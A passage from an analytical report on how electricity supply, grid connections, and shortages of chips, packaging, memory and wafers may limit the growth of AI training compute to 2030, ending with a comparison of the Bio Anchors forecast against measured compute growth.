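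Together, the three savings cut the power requirement by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives 208, and 208 times 27 MW is 5.6 GW, which Epoch AI rounded to 6 GW.

The assumption about longer runs looks the least safe. A developer whose run takes seven months can't use training methods discovered during that time, and AI methods improve quickly. In a later paper with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, Epoch AI expected runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. At 10% a year, the 2024 calculation gives nearly 10 GW instead of 6. But the same paper found that the leading AI chips had been improving by 40% a year, not 28%, and changing only that rate would lower the 6 GW figure to about 3 GW.

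Epoch AI and EPRI concluded that the largest AI training runs of 2030 would probably draw 4 to 16 GW. They expected the largest run's power demand to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year from a little over 100 MW, but they did not model whether anyone could supply that much power.

### How close the largest sites are

The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. In early November 2026, its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Tennessee could draw 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, 824 MW. These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which add roughly a fifth, so New Carlisle needs about 1.2 GW. A 6 GW training run would take nearly five sites of that size.

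According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that rate one site would reach 6 GW in late 2028. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, thought that there were places for a 1 GW data centre but that a place for a 5 GW one would be hard to find.

Existing sites have enough power for much larger training runs than any developer has disclosed. A 1.2 GW site could power about 730,000 H100s. At the speed Epoch AI assumes for training, these chips would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 216 days, or twenty times the compute used for Grok 4. Developers may not want to give a whole site to one run for that long, though, because they have other uses for their chips.

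Bio Anchors implies even less demand for power in the near term. On Cotra's schedule, the largest affordable training run in 2030 costs $4 billion and performs about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By Epoch AI's arithmetic, it would need less than 200 MW. A power shortage in the late 2020s would therefore slow the much faster compute growth seen so far, but still leave plenty of power for the growth Cotra assumed.

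### How much electricity data centres will use

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which projected 950 TWh for 2030. A few months later, the IEA's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projected roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

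About 3% of the electricity the world will use in 2030 is 1,000 TWh. A 6 GW run lasting 216 days would use 31 TWh, about 3% of that total. The world can easily generate that much, but delivering it to a few places is much harder. O'Sullivan (2026), citing the *Outlook*, reports in *Data centers and AI* that 93 large AI sites under construction will need around 50 GW, about as much as Great Britain uses at peak. In several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at peak.

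The largest training run's power also cannot grow faster than AI's total electricity use indefinitely. The April 2026 projections in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) put electricity use by AI-focused data centres at about 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW and a little over three times the 2025 level. At 2.2-fold a year, the lower of Epoch AI and EPRI's rates, the largest run's power would grow about fiftyfold over the same five years, to 6 GW. Both are possible because the largest run used less than 1% of AI's electricity in 2025 and would use about 11% in 2030. But if its power kept growing at that rate, the run would need all 53 GW before the end of 2033. Training power will therefore have to grow more slowly unless supply grows much faster after 2030 than before it.

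Even the 2030 run depends on how developers divide their power. Epoch AI and EPRI think it plausible that AI data centres in the United States will have more than 50 GW by then. The 2024 study assumed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of national AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run, which would be about 13 GW of a 50 GW total. But developers have been dividing their power about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the leading company put a third of its power into the run, it would have about 5.5 GW, almost exactly what the run needs. The IEA judges that inference already uses more energy than training, so competition for power within each company may increase.

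### How a site gets connected

A developer that wants grid power applies to the grid operator and joins a queue. The operator then studies whether the network can safely carry the new load and what construction is needed first. The utility may have to build a substation or a high-voltage line and install transformers. If the region lacks generating capacity, somebody must also build power stations, which have their own connection queue.

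Most of the times in this table come from the IEA's April report. The construction time for data centres comes from O'Sullivan, and the figures for transmission lines and new power stations come from Epoch AI's 2024 study.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building the data centre | 2 to 3 years |
| Getting a grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Building a transmission line | about 10 years in the United States |
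| Receiving transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Receiving gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Connecting a new power station | about 5 years in the United States |

(O'Sullivan gives a shorter time for lines and substations, about twice as long as for a data centre, or four to six years.)

Much of the work of building a data centre can go on in parallel, so the slowest step determines when it can open. In 2026 that step is the grid connection, including any lines and substations it requires. A developer can put up the building and order transformers while waiting, but the finished data centre needs either the connection or its own generators to run. A shortage of memory chips is also holding back AI data centres, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

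In Texas, the queue of large projects waiting for a grid connection, about three quarters of them data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Alberta in Canada received requests for 16 GW, also more than its peak demand, and its grid operator temporarily capped new data centres at 1.2 GW.

Nobody expects developers to build everything in the queue, and the IEA warns against treating it as a forecast. But an application for a project that will never be built can still delay a real one, because the grid operator has to study both. Many operators now ask for larger deposits and evidence that a project is ready, or connect whichever project is ready first. These reforms should shorten the queue fairly quickly, but they won't do much for a site that needs a new transmission line.

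### Why a high price doesn't solve the problem

Higher electricity prices do little to deter AI buyers during a shortage, as they would in most markets, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 costs about $30,000 and, running all year at 1,700 watts, uses about 15,000 kilowatt-hours. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI gives for American data centres, that electricity costs $1,300. If the owner replaces the chip after four years, the chip costs $7,500 a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the combined annual cost by about 15%.

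Each year that a chip sits idle waiting for power costs its owner $7,500, nearly six times the annual electricity bill for running it, and lets competitors get ahead. It therefore makes sense to pay several times the usual price for power that is available a year sooner.

Building power stations is also affordable. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear plant. Epoch AI estimated $900 per kilowatt for an ordinary gas plant and $2,500 for one with carbon capture. Paying for all the new plants and their fuel would add only about 20% to what developers spend on chips. That figure would rise to 40% by 2030, because the price of a FLOP is falling faster than the electricity it uses, so a dollar's worth of chips will draw about twice as much power.

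Bio Anchors counts electricity only as part of the price of compute. A 15% increase in that price delays the projected fall in prices by about six months. A developer that waits five years for a grid connection pays no more per FLOP, so the wait would not appear in the model.

### Permits and local opposition

Money is less effective against local opposition and regulatory limits. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth $98 billion, according to figures the IEA cites. Several jurisdictions have temporarily stopped accepting new data centres while grid operators work through the backlog, according to the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI.

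Opposition is strong partly because data centres cluster. They use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but as much as 20% to 30% of the electricity in the regions where most of them stand. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counts 21 large AI data centres that American developers are building, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Residents worry that they will pay for the new lines and power stations.

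If a utility builds for a data centre that never opens, other customers may have to cover the cost. Regulators or utilities in 24 American states have proposed or approved protections such as minimum bills for up to 20 years and fees for closing early. These protections may reduce opposition to data centres over electricity bills, though not over noise, water or AI itself.

### The United States and China

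American electricity demand was flat for decades, so utilities and equipment makers had little reason to keep the capacity to expand quickly. Demand is now rising, and data centres will account for about half of the growth this decade, according to Semafor's *global electricity demand to surge through 2030 report finds*. The Trump administration has pushed to delay coal plant closures to help meet the demand.

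China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has kept expanding its grid throughout the AI boom. Its government also plans where data centres go, and its "East Data, West Compute" programme builds them in the west of the country to serve the crowded east. In 2025 the country registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each. But senior officials, including the president, have warned against building too many data centres, and developers have cancelled many projects.

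Chinese sites are also much less capable. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China's main shortage seems to be advanced chips. Abundant electricity only partly makes up for that shortage, by allowing China to run more chips that are less efficient. A forecast based on American grid delays would therefore be too pessimistic about China if it could buy or make enough good chips.

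### Generating power on site

American developers are trying to avoid the queue for grid connections by building their own gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. Kauf estimates that these projects total 47 GW. Satellite images show that developers have begun clearing land or building for about one fifth of them.

A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, because some generators will always be out of service. By that estimate, a 6 GW training run needs 8 to 10 GW of generators. GE Vernova, one of the largest gas turbine manufacturers, plans to be able to make 24 GW of turbines a year by 2028, so supplying this run would take a third or more of the company's annual output.

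Those turbines are already in short supply. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and not only for data centres. Siemens Energy intends to raise its yearly capacity from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW by the end of the decade, but the large manufacturers are mostly expanding within their existing factories. After a long period of weak orders, they are wary of building for a boom that may end. Smaller suppliers are more ambitious. Boom Supersonic, a company founded to build airliners, plans to make 2 GW of turbines a year by 2028.

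AI data centres are also hard for a power station to supply because their demand can swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second. A gas turbine derived from a jet engine takes about five minutes to start and reach full output, so developers have to install batteries to cover the difference. On a large grid, millions of other users help smooth such swings, but grid operators have started setting limits on the swings there too.

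The IEA expects on-site gas plants for data centres to reach 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030. After allowing for spare generators, that would serve 9 to 20 GW of demand. In the United States, on-site projects would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity. This could power one or two very large training runs, but most new data centres would still have to wait for a grid connection.

New nuclear plants will probably arrive too late to help much this decade. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that agreements between data centre operators and developers of small reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, but these agreements depend on the reactors being built. Existing nuclear plants can supply data centres sooner, though this can leave less power for other users. When Amazon sought 960 MW from a plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected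 that the arrangement would let the company avoid its share of grid costs.

### Using less power at busy times

Grids have to be large enough to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, so they have spare capacity the rest of the year. A data centre that agrees to cut its demand in those hours can often connect without waiting for new lines. Grid operators call this a non-firm connection.

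Training suits such an agreement because a developer can save the model's state, stop, and resume a few hours later. Stopping for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, would waste about $75 of an H100's yearly cost of $7,500, while waiting a year for a connection would waste the full amount. Inference is less flexible because users want immediate answers, but a company with several sites can send some requests elsewhere, and batteries or generators can power a site during a short interruption.

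The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, and that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could let grids accept up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it is a poor guide to how many gigawatts AI would get. Connecting that much also depends on regulators changing their rules. But no other alternative to waiting in the queue offers as much capacity without new turbines or transmission lines, and these measures cost developers very little.

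### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get 6 GW in one place may be able to get 1 GW at each of six sites. Training processes data in batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each one. Several sites can each process part of a batch, then exchange their adjustments and begin the next batch with identical copies of the model. Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one campus.

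Distance limits how often the sites can exchange adjustments. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI considered a hypothetical 11,000 km loop of optical fibre connecting American data centres. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and each exchange requires two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million exchanges. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on more than 10¹⁶ tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio, that allows about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the compute of the run projected for 2030.

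The amount of data in each exchange is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one high-end network switch of 2024 would take about five seconds per exchange, which limits a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can lay more fibre and use many switches at once. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 connections could support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, at a modest cost compared with the chips.

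Power remained the tighter constraint. The study estimated that one campus could obtain 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while a network of sites could obtain 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Spreading a run across sites raises the upper limit on compute about sevenfold, but the developer still needs a large share of the country's electricity.

Reinforcement learning should make it easier to spread training across sites, because the chips that generate attempts at tasks need only a fairly recent copy of the model and a way to return their results. They don't have to exchange adjustments to the model after every batch. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, developers can make more use of smaller sites wherever power is available.

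### Moving abroad

Developers can also build in countries with more power to spare. The IEA counts almost 10 GW of planned projects in the Middle East, and the very large sites it counts there total about ten times the region's existing data centre capacity. Southeast Asia has more than 6 GW of proposed projects, with especially fast growth in Malaysia. India has introduced new tax incentives.

These plans are uncertain because a handful of projects make up most of the total. A single gigawatt-scale site can exceed a country's entire data centre capacity, so the country's grid may need as much work as an American one. The 2026 war in the Middle East added another risk, since the IEA reports attacks on data centres in conflict zones. Even if developers built all 16 GW planned in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, it would be a small part of the 120 GW of new data centre capacity that the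 IEA expects worldwide by 2030, according to O'Sullivan.

### How long a shortage could last

None of these obstacles looks permanent. From 2000 to 2010, the United States added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity, an average of 25 GW a year, without AI spending to fund it. At that pace, it could build enough capacity for a 6 GW training run, including spare generators, in about five months. Epoch AI thought that supplying much more than 100 GW to AI would take an unprecedented effort, partly because gas plants on that scale need new wells and pipelines, but it did not identify a fixed limit.

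The IEA expects electricity and grid bottlenecks to hold back data centres mainly until 2030, then ease as manufacturers and grid operators complete their investments. A developer that fails to get a grid connection in 2027 may have to wait until the early 2030s.

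## Chips, packaging and memory

A data center developer with enough electricity still needs AI chips, and since 2023 buyers have wanted more than the industry could make. Each chip combines a processor, several stacks of memory and the packaging that joins them. Different companies supply these parts, and a shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips.

### From wafer to server

Factories make many processors at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern on the wafer, one layer at a time. The smallest features require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV lithography machines.

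Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but pay the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced wafers. For AI chips in 2025, "advanced" meant the 5-nanometre manufacturing process and the newer 3-nanometre one. TSMC's only competitors at this level are Samsung and Intel.

Ordinary memory cannot supply data as fast as an AI processor can use it. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

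The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, mostly by CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring dense enough for them to exchange data at full speed. The processor leaves the wafer factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about eight weeks before it ships.

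The package then goes onto a circuit board and the board into a server, and electrical and optical links connect thousands of servers. These later parts can run short too. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026) describes multi-year contracts for substrates, the layered bases that connect packages to boards. Optical links also compete with processors for wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, reports that the optical links for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, use 3-nanometre signal-processing chips.

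The table compares the main stages. ASML's plans come from Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026), and the outlook for wafers comes from Chiam and colleagues. The waiting time for packaging equipment comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). The other figures come from Epoch AI.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Size in 2025 | Expansion |
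|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | €11.7 billion in company sales in one quarter of 2026 | 30% more capacity in 2027, possibly another 30% in 2028 |
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | Needs new factory space; TSMC short until about 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion in sales | Shortage likely to last through 2027 |
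| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month by December | 7 to 9 months or more for equipment to arrive |

### How many chips a 2030 training run needs

Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 estimated how many chips a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. At the speed the study assumed, the run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents about five months. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million.

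The study then estimated how many chips the industry could make:

1. It put the output of advanced wafers in early 2024 at 100,000 to 330,000 a month and assumed growth of 5% to 20% a year. That gives 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030.
2. It expected about 20% of them to go to AI chips.
3. It assumed that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year, as fast as suppliers were expanding packaging and HBM.
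4. It gave the leading developer 10% to 40% of the resulting stock, put about 80% of that share into training, and let a run last two to nine months.

Epoch AI's median estimate was that a single run could use 100 million H100-equivalents and reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times the projected requirement. The range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The earlier figure of 100 million was the world total behind a smaller run.

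Packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the limits in this model. Wafers looked plentiful, because the 2 million H100s that Nvidia was expected to sell in 2024 would take only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. If TSMC devoted all its advanced wafers to AI until 2030, and packaging and memory kept up, the largest possible training run would be about ten times bigger.

The total of 100 million no longer looks very demanding. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world supply at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. Supply would have to grow by 46% a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2030, and it recently grew 2.6-fold in one year. But the calculation assumes that the developer uses every chip it owns for one training run. If it could use only a third of them, the world would need 300 million, which requires growth of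 about 82% a year. Whether supply can grow that fast depends on the suppliers of each component.

### Packaging

Epoch AI was right that packaging would be an early limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded faster than it had planned:

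| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3-fold |

The figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI. The 2026 figure is an estimate by the market research firm TrendForce, cited in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. The 2027 figure comes from market rumours reported by Chen. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives the 2028 figure as TSMC's plan. In 2024 TSMC announced growth of 60% a year through 2026, which would have given it about 87,000 wafers a month by now, a third less than TrendForce's estimate.

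Packaging was easier to expand than the other stages because the equipment arrives within months and other companies can do some of the work. Nvidia turned to Amkor to package chips intended for China, and Amazon and Google have begun to use Intel's rival method, EMIB.

Accounts from 2026 disagree about how much the shortage has eased. TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20% early in the year to 10% by year-end. In March, Chiam and colleagues described packaging as tight but easing, and explained that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer factories could fill. But in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) still described a shortage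 in September.

These accounts are compatible if demand grew almost as fast as capacity. The shortage also looks worse to smaller buyers because Nvidia secured about 650,000 wafers for 2026, roughly half the year's output by Creative Strategies' estimate in *Masters of the Supply Chain*. But when supply nearly doubles each year, a 10% shortfall delays the industry by only a couple of months.

### Memory

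As packaging became easier to get, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main limit. American export controls had just cut off Chinese buyers, who bought a large share of the world's HBM in 2024. Even so, the four American designers used nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025.

Demand for memory grows faster than the number of chips because each new generation of chips carries more memory. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell chips, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The four designers' total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

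HBM also takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, approaching four times with the latest version, HBM4. A memory maker that switches production to HBM therefore gives up about three bits of ordinary memory for every bit of HBM it gains. This has made memory scarce for phones, computers and ordinary servers as well. In February 2026 Patel, Wang and Xie reported in *Memory Mania*, another SemiAnalysis article, that memory prices were doubling again and were still far from their peak.

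High prices for ordinary memory then made the HBM shortage harder to fix. Memory makers had expanded HBM production because it was more profitable, but by early 2026 the profit margin on ordinary memory had nearly matched or even exceeded that on HBM. HBM prices could not rise as quickly because they are negotiated in advance under contracts. Chiam and colleagues expected that AI companies would have to offer more in the negotiations for 2027 to get additional supply.

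AI companies can probably afford to fund new memory production. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines to equip them. Doing so can get them a larger share of future memory, but the factories still take time to build.

### TSMC's newest wafers

Epoch AI's expectation that wafers would not be a limit held for only about two years. In 2025 the four designers used about 12% of the world's advanced wafers, and could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers. But in 2026 most of the industry moved to the 3-nanometre process at once. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and most of AMD's new chips all use it, as do the ordinary processors and network switches that go with some of them.

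Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some production steps to other factories. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where chips are made. They thought TSMC would not be able to fully meet demand for another two years.

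This shortage of the newest wafers doesn't refute Epoch AI's estimate of how many advanced wafers the world could produce by 2030. According to Chiam and colleagues, one 3-nanometre wafer yields about 14 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. The TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, so a wafer provides roughly 34. At that rate, 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 3 million wafers, a little less than the world's advanced output in 2025. The 2024 study projected that AI chips would receive between 2 million and 7 million wafers by 2030. The 3-million-wafer estimate leaves out wafers for memory and networking, but it suggests that the problem is how quickly TSMC can build 3-nanometre and newer capacity.

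### The machines that make the chips

By mid-2026 the shortage had reached the companies that equip chip factories. According to Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026), Wei told reporters in June that TSMC could not get enough equipment for making advanced chips, and that equipment makers blamed shortages of components from their own suppliers.

ASML said in October that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 and that it was studying a further expansion, as Nordqvist reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). Customers were already trying to secure machines for 2030, according to Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, had suggested in March that EUV machines were becoming the next bottleneck.

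A shortage of new lithography machines limits how fast chip output can grow a year or more later. It does not reduce current output, because the machines already in factories keep printing wafers. The shortage affects several parts of an AI chip at once, because makers of processors and memory both buy EUV machines from ASML. If TSMC gets more of them, SK Hynix may have to wait, and the number of finished chips may hardly change.

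### Why suppliers don't build faster

Chip suppliers have good reasons to build less capacity than their customers ask for. A factory takes years to build and many more to pay for itself. If AI spending falls in the meantime, the supplier is left with an expensive factory and too few orders. A supplier that builds too little can still sell everything it makes at a high price. Customers face the opposite risk, since a developer without chips may lose its market to a competitor.

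Memory makers have particular reason to be careful about adding capacity, because their industry has a long history of shortages followed by gluts. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Howell (2026) warns that the present shortage could also lead to overcapacity. TSMC was cautious too. Its yearly investment did not exceed its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022.

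Chip output grows more slowly than investment. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by about 15% a year, while its wafer capacity grew by about 8%. Epoch AI extrapolated from this that if spending grew by 50% a year, capacity would grow by about 27%. TSMC could do better than this simple extrapolation by concentrating its spending on AI. But however much it spends, it cannot buy more EUV machines than ASML builds.

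The suppliers also have to expand together. Extra packaging lines are of little use without processors to package, and the processors also need memory. Each company therefore tries to guess how fast the others will build, and the most cautious one limits how fast output can grow. Advance payments and long contracts help because they move some of the risk to customers. Wei expects supply and demand to balance eventually, since nobody in the industry wants a third year of shortages.

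### Concentration in Taiwan

Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop production of nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but at least some wafers from Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. HBM from South Korea also has to go to TSMC, so Korean factories could keep working but have nowhere to send it.

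If the supply of new chips were cut off, the chips already in data centres would keep running. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Developers could still use their models and train new ones, but they would have to take chips from other uses for larger training runs. Effective compute could not keep growing for long without better algorithms.

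The length of such an interruption would depend on how quickly other companies could replace TSMC. Wei dismisses the competition, saying that TSMC's South Korean rival, Samsung, aimed to catch up within ten years and had set the same goal twenty years ago. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and governments would spend far more in an emergency than Samsung has spent in ordinary competition. Still, replacing TSMC would take much longer than ending any of the present shortages. Of all the threats to chip supply, such an interruption is the most likely to delay AI by many years.

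China would not necessarily gain much from the loss. Huawei makes its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain, but they were only about 6% of the AI chips produced in 2025. Export controls also keep China from buying EUV machines.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Some large AI companies have responded to the shortage of Nvidia's chips by designing their own. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips are faster, the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Meta and Microsoft have chip programmes too, but Epoch AI notes that they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

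Designing a chip in-house saves a company from paying Nvidia's profit margin and lets it tailor the chip to its own models. But it adds little to the total supply while TSMC's wafers are scarce, because a wafer used for TPUs cannot also be used for Nvidia chips. It adds more when the design performs better per wafer and per stack of memory, or when it uses a factory that would otherwise not make AI chips, as with Intel's packaging and the Tesla chips that Samsung has agreed to make.

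### More compute from each chip

The industry can also deliver more compute by improving the performance of each chip. The performance of a leading AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Combined with growth of about 56% a year in the number of chips, that would produce the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute sold.

Some of this improvement will be hard to repeat. Part of it came from cutting the precision of AI chips' arithmetic from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which leaves little room for further cuts. New chips are also faster partly because they use more silicon and more memory, so gains in performance per chip overstate gains in compute per wafer. A Rubin chip, for example, takes about twice as much 3-nanometre wafer area as a seventh-generation TPU.

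### Taking capacity from phones and computers

AI companies can also outbid other industries, which has already eased the shortage somewhat. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 3-nanometre smartphone wafers to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPUs in 2026. Each TPU is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so the TPUs would add the equivalent of nearly 4 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the start of that year.

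Those chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A 25% fall in sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free enough wafers to make only about a quarter more HBM. The fall would release ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit. Chiam and colleagues expected sales to fall by 10% to 15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for this.

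AI can take over chip capacity from phone and computer makers only once, and they will not give up all of it. Going from 12% of the world's advanced wafers to all of them would multiply AI's share by eight. If the compute sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, compute per wafer grows 1.6-fold a year, and total wafer output grows 10% a year, AI chips would need every advanced wafer by about 2031. The 1.6-fold figure is generous, so the limit would probably come earlier. On the 3-nanometre process, AI will need nearly every wafer in 2027.

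After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as factory output. If wafer output grew by 27% a year, as Epoch AI thought possible with much higher investment, and compute per wafer still rose 1.6-fold, the compute sold would double every year. At TSMC's historical rate of 8%, it would grow about 1.7-fold. Either would be a marked slowdown from 2.5-fold, but Cotra's trends in spending and hardware prices together imply that the compute used in the largest training run grows only about 1.7-fold a year.

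Her forecast also starts from a much lower level. She expected a run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to be affordable in 2030, which would need about 600,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's arithmetic. Broadcom shipped more than three times that much computing power to TPU customers in one quarter of 2026.

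## How slower growth in compute would change the pace of AI progress

Shortages of power and chips could slow the growth of compute well below its recent rate, but compute could still grow as fast as Cotra assumed. The effect on her forecast dates depends heavily on progress in algorithms, which has been much faster than she expected.

### Forecast and measured growth

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares forecast with measured growth, using figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI's data. The forecast had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year. (It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice.)

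Cotra's forecast of physical compute was close. At the prices she assumed, a $1 billion training run in 2025 would perform 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 that year. Her large error was on algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by 200% a year.

Cotra's main source for the rate of algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test like this one but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained.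 According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that it was faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on matching AlexNet, which had become easy.

Two corrections to this comparison widen the gap between forecast and measured growth in effective compute. Cotra's assumptions from 2025 onwards imply growth of only about 2.3-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. Epoch AI now estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Multiplied by threefold annual algorithmic progress, that gives growth in effective compute of about 15-fold a year.

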